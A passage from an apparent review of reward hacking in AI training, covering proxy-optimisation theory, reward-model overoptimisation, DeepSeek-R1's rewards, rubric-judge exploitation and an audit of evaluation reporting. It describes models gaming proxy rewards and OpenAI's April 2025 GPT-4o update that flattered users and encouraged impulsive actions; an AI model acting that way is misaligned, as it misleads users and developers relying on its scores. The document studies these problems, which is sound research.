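Most things people value are closer to the second case, since extra ad revenue matters less when there is already a lot of it, and well-being matters more when it is scarce. But many omitted properties have a natural minimum. The share of answers that include urgent advice can't fall below zero, so for that property the theorem gives no reason to expect unlimited loss. Losing all the urgent advice could still be very harmful.

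### How much of the behaviour the score drives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's program cares about nothing but the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a theoretical preprint from March 2026, consider a system that responds partly to its score and partly to what people actually want. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has *N* dimensions, and *N* is at least 2.
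2. The evaluation covers only *K* of these dimensions, and *K* is less than *N*.
3. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. When a system has several tools, the number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools as well as with the number of tools.

Wang and Huang also assume that the system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities. Let *wᵢ* be the value that people place on property *i*, and *rᵢ* its weight in the reward. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the score drives behaviour. The system gives a measured property the weight λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ*, but an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)*wᵢ*. They prove that, if extra effort has diminishing returns, an unmeasured property never gets more than it would under the best division of effort, and the total value is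 lower than it could be.

Suppose people value two properties equally (*w* = 1 for both), and the evaluation scores only one of them, with a reward weight of 1. The system's weights are then 1 for the measured property and 1 − λ for the other. If quality is the square root of effort, the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. When λ is 0.5, the squares are 1 and 0.25, so 80% of the effort goes to the measured property. The table compares the results with an even split, which is the best division.

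| λ | Effort on the measured and unmeasured property | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% and 20% | +26% | −37% | −5% |
| 0.9 | 99% and 1% | +41% | −86% | −23% |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | +41% | −100% | −29% |

Someone who mainly needs the unmeasured property has lost more than a third of it, even though total value has fallen by only 5%. These figures depend on the square-root assumption, and other kinds of diminishing returns would give different ones.

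Wang and Huang define a *distortion index* for each property as the weight the system gives it divided by its value to people. When λ is 0.5, the index in this example is 1 for the measured property and 0.5 for the unmeasured one. Unmeasured properties always have the lowest index, 1 − λ. For a reward computed by a neural network, they propose calculating the reward weights from the network and using surveys or expert judgement to estimate how much people value each property. A developer could then see which properties are at risk before releasing the system.

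They are wrong to state that a measured property gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. One property's index is informative only in comparison with the others. In the example, the measured property's index is exactly 1, yet its share of the effort rises from 50% to 80%. If its reward weight were 0.8, its index would be 0.9 and it would still get 76%. A developer also has to list the properties before calculating the index, so the index can't reveal one that nobody thought of.

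### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools, because using two tools together can go wrong in ways that using either alone can't. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one dimension of quality, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Suppose evaluators check five dimensions per tool. They would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions (91%) with 10 tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 (10%) with 100. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless the number of dimensions checked grows with the square of the number of tools.

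That much follows from the fifth axiom. Wang and Huang then conclude that the distortion grows without bound, which doesn't follow if λ and the reward weights stay the same. In a version of the square-root example with many equally valued properties and λ at 0.5, the loss of value is 5% when the score covers half of them, 3.5% when it covers one in ten, and 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. A score that covers very few properties can draw effort only towards those few, and the system divides the rest of its effort properly. With λ at 0.9, the loss rises from 23% at half coverage to 42% at one in ten, then falls back to 23% at one in a hundred.

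The conclusion could still be right if the few measured properties carried more and more of the reward weight, as they might when a developer rewards an agent only for its final result. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether it gets worse on qualities nobody is scoring. This would help settle the question, but their preprint doesn't report such a test.

They also count a single overall score as covering one dimension because it is one number, though that number can depend on many properties. If the score in the two-property example were the sum of both qualities, effort would stay at 50% on each and there would be no loss.

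### When an unmeasured property improves too

All these models depend on competition for a shared resource. If a diagnostic model has room for another sentence and nothing in training favours shorter answers, a better diagnosis doesn't have to displace the urgent advice. Rewarding one property can also improve another. Wang and Huang accept that more careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, but they still expect some loss wherever an unmeasured property isn't perfectly correlated with the measured ones.

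An unmeasured property can also improve if training makes the system more capable overall. In the example with λ at 0.5, the unmeasured property gets 20% of the effort instead of 50%, so it improves only if total effective effort grows to more than 2.5 times its original level. With λ at 0.9, total effort would have to grow about fiftyfold. So a developer may truthfully report that every quality has improved since the last version, even though the training reward has made some of them worse than they could have been. Wang and Huang compare the result with the best possible division of effort, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example concerns a result worse than the starting point.

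The damage also depends on how far the proxy is optimised. Theorem 1 describes the point where the proxy can't go any higher, but developers usually stop training before that. In the recommendation example, stopping when the proxy reaches 10 gives the best possible result, and stopping at 13 still leaves users better off than at the start. Developers can't tell from the proxy where to stop, so they need some other check on quality.

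### Which omissions are safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much stricter standard. They call a proxy *hackable* if any switch from one *policy* (a rule for how a system acts) to another raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, even if training would never make that switch.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, and the proxy gives points for the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. This omission is safe because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower with the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. In this setting, leaving rooms out is safe as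 long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more to the owner than any single included room.

Even the safe omission becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, with one that always cleans only the kitchen. On average, the first scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0) but lower for the owner (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same reward. With a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither of these.

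By this standard, practically every reward in AI is hackable, so a developer can't use it to judge how likely damage is. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would give no credit for solving climate change, but this does no harm because the robot is very unlikely to discover how to do that while it learns to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by other researchers in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

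### Limiting how far the system moves

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition, based on how the system behaved before training, which it calls the *base policy*. A proxy must have a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy did.

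In one example, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The aim is to cut total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, a sensible choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in normal traffic. But the cars can raise average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem doesn't show up in data from normal traffic. Similarly, a medical model's correct diagnoses may usually come with the right advice before training, but training it only to diagnose correctly could break that link.

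Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The last term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and it grows especially large when rare behaviour becomes common. If a system goes from doing something 1% of the time to half the time, χ² is about 24.

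Suppose *r* is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. If the system changed more to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.375 and the true reward may have fallen. To use the formula, a developer has to estimate *r*, for instance by having experts rate a sample of the system's ordinary outputs.

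The remedy is therefore to subtract a penalty from the reward when the system moves away from the base policy. Developers of language models already do this with a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises rare behaviour less heavily. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in five environments. The table shows the true reward in four of them (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

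| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy, no penalty | Trained on proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without the penalty, training on the proxy did serious damage in every case. With it, the results were better than the base policy. In traffic and insulin dosing, the penalised system achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political consequences of decisions, it achieved only 11%. A system that has to stay close to the base policy can't improve much if that policy was far from the best.

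These results use the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer who can't measure the true reward would find harder to choose. For the language model, the "true" reward was itself a proxy, the score from a larger and more robust reward model.

The penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in individual actions led to little or no improvement on the base policy, while penalising changes in the states the patient reached worked well. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

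### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine a stricter limit, under which the program must leave the omitted attributes as they are. This prevents the damage, but in the recommendation example it also prevents any improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, all of the resource is in use and the proxy can't rise above 2. But a system that starts at (3, 3, 3, 3) has spare resource, so it can raise *A* and *B* to 6.4 each. This brings utility to 18.8, compared with 14.1 when the program can lower the other two.

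Their other remedy is for people to check the results at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the program off. To decide what belongs in the proxy, they calculate each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute divided by the resource the increase uses. In the recommendation example, this is 1/(2*s*) for an attribute with value *s*. At the start, it is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so *A* + *B* is the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and people should switch the program off.

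Improvement is guaranteed only if the program changes things slowly compared with how often people check. The program must also waste nothing, lowering an omitted attribute only to raise a measured one. Without the second condition, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, so the only safe choice is never to run it.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each stage, people put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and hold the others fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the program could first trade diversity for ad revenue until both are 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. It could then do the same with well-being and engagement, which raises utility to the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best state whenever their assumptions hold, including diminishing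 returns.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a more modest result for proxies that people correct using feedback. Under its assumptions, the repaired proxy isn't hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, so the policy that maximises it does at least as well as the starting policy.

Updating a proxy takes information that the proxy can't provide. To calculate the sensitivities, people have to know the current level of diversity and well-being, which they left out of the proxy partly because both are hard to measure. But they only have to measure them at each check, whereas including them in the reward would mean measuring them for every output. Physicians couldn't read millions of training answers, but they could read a hundred between rounds of training and notice that the advice to go to hospital was disappearing.

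## What training signals have left out in practice

Developers use *reinforcement learning* to train language models by trial and error. The training program samples several outputs for a prompt, scores each one and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a model of human preferences, an automatic check such as unit tests, or a language model that applies a rubric. All three kinds of score have left out properties that users care about.

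### One update, step by step

Most of these methods use a rule called the *policy gradient*. Suppose the program samples *G* outputs for a prompt *x*, and let π(*yᵢ* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to output *yᵢ*. The program moves the weights a small step in the direction

(1/*G*) Σ *Aᵢ* ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*)

Here ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the direction that raises the log-probability of *yᵢ* fastest. *Aᵢ* is the output's *advantage*, which measures how far its reward is above or below the average. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of this rule for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where

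*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

DeepSeek's full method also limits how far one step can change an output's probability.

Suppose a model writes four solutions to a maths problem and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first two solutions are right, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean (0.5) and dividing by their standard deviation (also 0.5) gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The first solution is clear, while the second reaches the same answer through half-finished sentences in two languages. The update reinforces both equally because they have the same advantage. If all four solutions had been right, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem, even if only one solution was readable.

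### How an unscored property drifts

Reinforcing the two solutions equally leaves readability unchanged only if readable solutions are as common among right answers as among wrong ones. Let *uᵢ* be 1 if solution *i* is readable and 0 if it isn't. The effect of one update on readability is roughly (1/*G*) Σ *Aᵢuᵢ*, the covariance between advantage and readability. If one right solution and one wrong solution are readable, the covariance is (1 − 1)/4 = 0. If both wrong solutions are readable but only one right solution is, it is (1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25, so training makes readable solutions rarer even though the reward doesn't score readability. Chance imbalances in the samples can also add up over thousands of updates, because the reward doesn't correct them.

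The KL penalty on distance from the original model, π₀, can limit this drift. It changes each output's reward to *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then produces each output with probability proportional to π₀(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β). Two outputs with the same reward keep their original ratio of probabilities, so if clear correct solutions were nine times as common as jumbled ones, they stay nine times as common.

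The penalty only partly offsets the effect of a correlation between the reward and an unscored property such as readability. Suppose half the original model's solutions are right, and that 60% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones are readable, so 75% are readable overall. With a strong penalty (β of about 0.9), the best policy gets 75% right, and 67.5% of its solutions are readable. With a very weak penalty, nearly all solutions are right but only about 60% are readable. A developer who wants the higher accuracy has to accept less readable solutions or start scoring readability.

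DeepSeek used a weak penalty (β = 0.001) for diverging from a reference model. Every 400 steps, it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, about 26 times over the 10,400-step run. This kind of penalty limits how fast a model changes but not how far it can end up from where it started.

### Rewards learned from human choices

No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

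P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))

where *r* is the reward and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. If one answer's reward is 1 higher, the formula predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88% of the time.

A mild preference among raters can have a large effect once it becomes a reward. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. The formula turns this into a bonus of about 0.2 for the longer answer. Raters would still choose the shorter answer in 45 of 100 such pairs, but the reward model scores the longer one higher in all 100, so training consistently pushes answers to be longer.

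Raters also can't judge what they don't know or can't see. A rater without medical training may not realise that answer B, which names ketoacidosis but doesn't send the woman to hospital, is dangerous. If both answers in a pair lack the urgent advice, the choice between them gives no information about that advice. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey and position paper, notes that metrics and reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, and that experts who can judge long answers are hard to hire. It also cites a finding that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly difficult to detect.

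Other studies in Gehrmann's survey found that reward models can favour long or confident-sounding answers and put style over content. They can also give different results when the same answers appear in a different order. Related work describes *sycophancy*, in which models learn to match users' beliefs rather than give truthful answers. The survey lists these biases but doesn't report how large each one is.

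Developers try to remove length bias. When DeepSeek built its reward model for helpfulness, it kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths across its dataset of 66,000 pairs. Another approach is to correct for length during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this on methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The correction changed how much quality improved for a given distance from the original model, but it didn't stop quality from falling when training went too far, and may have made the decline worse.

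### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, one of two accounts published within days, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

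The longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. They included changes to memory and to how recent the data was, as well as an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

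Changes to training signals that are harmless separately can do damage together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change gives feedback a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change shifts another fifth to signals that favour agreeable answers in the same way, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tests the two changes separately sees the honest answer score higher both times.

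Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also responded positively. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked it. OpenAI launched the update, giving the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

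Both the new reward and the A/B test relied on what users liked at the time, so a flattering answer could score well in both even if it harmed the user later. The A/B test therefore gave little protection against a fault in the reward. OpenAI said afterwards it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

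These are OpenAI's own accounts of its mistake. They include no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no results from training the same model without the thumbs-up signal. They are good evidence of what OpenAI tested, but only suggestive evidence of which change caused the problem.

### How far to optimise a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes a reward model's score ever higher. Asking people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

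The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. If the system generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score is close to

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the penalty strength above). With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, keeping the best of 12 answers gives the largest gain, about 0.6 standard deviations. Keeping the best of 1,400 gives no gain at all, because by then the selection mostly finds answers that the proxy overrates. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with log *d* in place of the second *d* fitted better.

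Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy score would be real on average, so the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause. One possible cause is that the proxy gives the wrong scores to unusual answers that appear only under heavy optimisation.

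More preference data and larger reward models gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score a model reached at a given distance from its starting point. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping sooner, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

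Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence from the starting model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*). In their model, more data adds little because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. A hundredfold increase in data, from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √log *M* by only about 25%. A developer should therefore raise *K* only in proportion to log *M*.

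They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. But in this study, as in the 2022 one, the gold model defines quality, so the results can show how a proxy fails to match the gold model, and not what that model leaves out. For example, if raters can't recognise a medical emergency, more of their comparisons would only make a model better at predicting their choices.

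### Rewards that a program can check

A *verifiable reward* avoids some of these problems because a program computes it, for example by comparing a final answer with the correct one or running tests on code. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained only on such rewards. Half the reward was for a correct result and half for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek used no reward model for R1-Zero because it had found that reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

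R1-Zero improved at what its reward measured. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain this gain, since R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics contest held after the base model's training data cut-off.

Training also changed some behaviour that the reward did not score. Words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in R1-Zero's reasoning. If reconsidering a step makes a right answer more likely, its covariance with the reward is positive and training encourages it. But the reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

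DeepSeek tested the language problem in a separate experiment on a smaller model. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training unless the model received a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which kept it stable. With this reward, the model did about as well in maths but slightly worse in coding, as one would expect if mixing languages sometimes helped it solve coding problems. DeepSeek accepted the slightly lower coding performance to make the reasoning easier to read.

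The finished model, R1, also learned from about 800,000 example answers and from rewards for language consistency, helpfulness and safety. The table compares it with R1-Zero.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.3 | 30.1 |
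| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended answers, judged by a language model | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Training on right answers produced a model that was nearly as good as R1 at maths and better on the science questions, but far worse at following instructions. The comparison can't show how much of R1's improvement came from its rewards and how much from the example answers.

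When DeepSeek trained on the helpfulness reward for longer, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. With that limit, R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 during the stage.

The secure-code benchmark showed a similar gap in 2026 models, which often wrote code that worked but was insecure. That study tested finished models rather than comparing training rewards, so it can't show whether training on functional tests caused the gap. DeepSeek's language experiment is better evidence about cause because it compared training with and without the reward.

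### Rubrics and model judges

To reward more than a correct final answer, developers can write a rubric for each prompt and have a language model, the *judge*, decide which criteria an answer meets. When all the criteria describe desirable properties, the reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earns. If the rubric for the ketoacidosis question gives points for urgent advice as well as the diagnosis, training will favour answer A over answer B.

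Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well rubric-based training works. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more advanced models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers as a panel, using the same rubrics.

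With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria the model had just started to get credit for and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. In medicine this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, and in science from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

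The researchers sorted 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake:

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A judge might give full credit for "go to hospital and keep taking your insulin" when the answer mentions only the hospital.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, such as a missing reason.
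- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something related but not specific enough, such as a general remark about diabetes in place of the required warning.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without the panel. They compared how probable the model's answers were with and without the rubric in the prompt. As training teaches the model to answer as if it had the rubric, the difference shrinks. This measure correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the panel's score came from the same rubrics, so a developer can't rely on the measure to reveal a property that the rubrics omit.

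To look for such properties, the researchers had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. It also rated the answers on five qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
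|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria for including a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% was for avoiding something undesirable or for statements that the judge had to verify as true. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Listing every false or irrelevant statement that an answer about ketoacidosis might add is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention.

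This evidence is correlational, and the researchers haven't tested whether rubrics with more negative criteria would prevent the decline. They ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary with the random seed. Human experts checked the panel's judgements on individual criteria but not its overall preferences, and judges without a rubric may simply dislike long answers. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the strong-judge model was still improving at the end of training. But 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to including things, so its scores may leave out the same problems.

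Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) introduces a rubric reward that changes during training, so that a model can't easily raise its score with a fixed template. The study found that reward hacking sets in late in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for weaknesses before training begins, on the grounds that rubrics updated during training adapt only to behaviour the model has already shown.

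*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases, and random noise. Reward hacking means that training increases the bias term. This fits a judge that overrates long or flattering answers, but the formula has no separate term for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of the same judges with and without a rubric suggests that developers need to track both the judge's biases and the rubric's omissions.

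### Why two fields repeat each other's mistakes

Researchers who study evaluation metrics ran into many of these problems years before modern reward models. In the 2010s, developers trained translation and summarisation systems on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words or phrases an output shares with a reference text. Gehrmann reports that some systems learned to produce text that scored well but didn't read fluently. Researchers responded by combining this training with ordinary training, adding further rewards by hand and developing metrics that compare meaning instead of words.

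Reward models do nearly the same job as these metrics, since both score a text's quality. But the developers of reward models took little from the earlier work. InstructGPT was an influential early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 paper on it cites none of the research on reinforcement learning for text generation and doesn't evaluate the reward model.

To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and used keywords to sort the works they cited. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning. Those papers mostly cited work from machine-learning conferences, whereas papers on metrics also cited language and vision research. Keywords are a crude way to classify papers, but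 the pattern was stable from year to year. Researchers who use different terms and read different conferences can easily rediscover the same length bias and devise separate remedies for it.

Separate benchmarks make this worse. One group of researchers found that reward models did poorly at choosing the better of two similar translations and concluded that the task needed more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tested any translation metric. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022. For translations from English into Chinese, it chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From English into German, it was about level with the best model. It was clearly worse in both directions into English, where it scored 59% and the best models scored 71% and 77%. Existing metrics are therefore worth testing, but they don't consistently outperform language models.

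In the other experiment, Gehrmann compared automatic and human judgements of whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. A specialised metric's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best general language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters had agreed on only 73%. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text. Judges that rely on the same features may make the same mistakes, which would make agreement within panels like Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker evidence that the judges are right.

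Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods and data but not to merge, because a measure that developers train on becomes less useful for evaluation. *DeepSeek-R1* contains a possible example. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs for the helpfulness reward using the prompt format of ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. DeepSeek reported that R1's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the stage that used this reward. R1 may well have become more helpful, but training also taught it to do well in the kind of comparison ArenaHard uses, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

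## What reporting standards ask for and what published reports contain

People can spot the overlap between R1's training and ArenaHard only because DeepSeek described how it labelled its training pairs. Most published scores come with far less information. Evaluators may not report how they got a score, such as the prompts and settings, or what the score doesn't cover. Knowing the settings lets other people repeat a test, but even an exact repeat of the diagnosis benchmark will produce marks that ignore whether the patient needs to go to hospital.

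### An audit of about 102,000 results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents what appears to be the largest audit of evaluation reporting so far. The audit covers about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results come from Every Eval Ever, a community repository that collects them from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers. The benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a program that uses a language model to extract facts from papers and dataset pages. The researchers' software also matches up model names, because different sources may list the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

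It then traces each score to the part of the benchmark it came from. In the paper's example, the claim that GPT-5 achieved 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Someone who saw only "MATH: 0.994" might compare it with another model's score on a different set of questions.

The software computes four signals from these records:

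- Reproducibility: for each combination of model, benchmark and metric, does the record give the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) and the maximum length of an answer? For agents, it also looks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. One missing item is enough to raise a flag.
- Completeness: what share of 28 fields has someone filled in for this benchmark? They cover its goals, construct, scoring, intended uses and known limitations, among other things.
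- Provenance: did the model's developer report the score, or did an outsider? This signal also lists known risks of the benchmark.
- Comparability: where there are at least two reports of the same result, do they differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed?

Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one reproducibility field. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent evaluation records included the plan or the limits. These details can change a score. For example, if a low length limit cuts off a model's reasoning before an answer, the model gets zero for a problem it might have solved.

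For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the audit had reports from both the model's developer and outsiders. The developers' records contained none of the basic reproducibility fields, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. But the audit counts only what is in its database, so it would miss, for example, a temperature setting that a developer reported in a long PDF and nobody copied into the repository.

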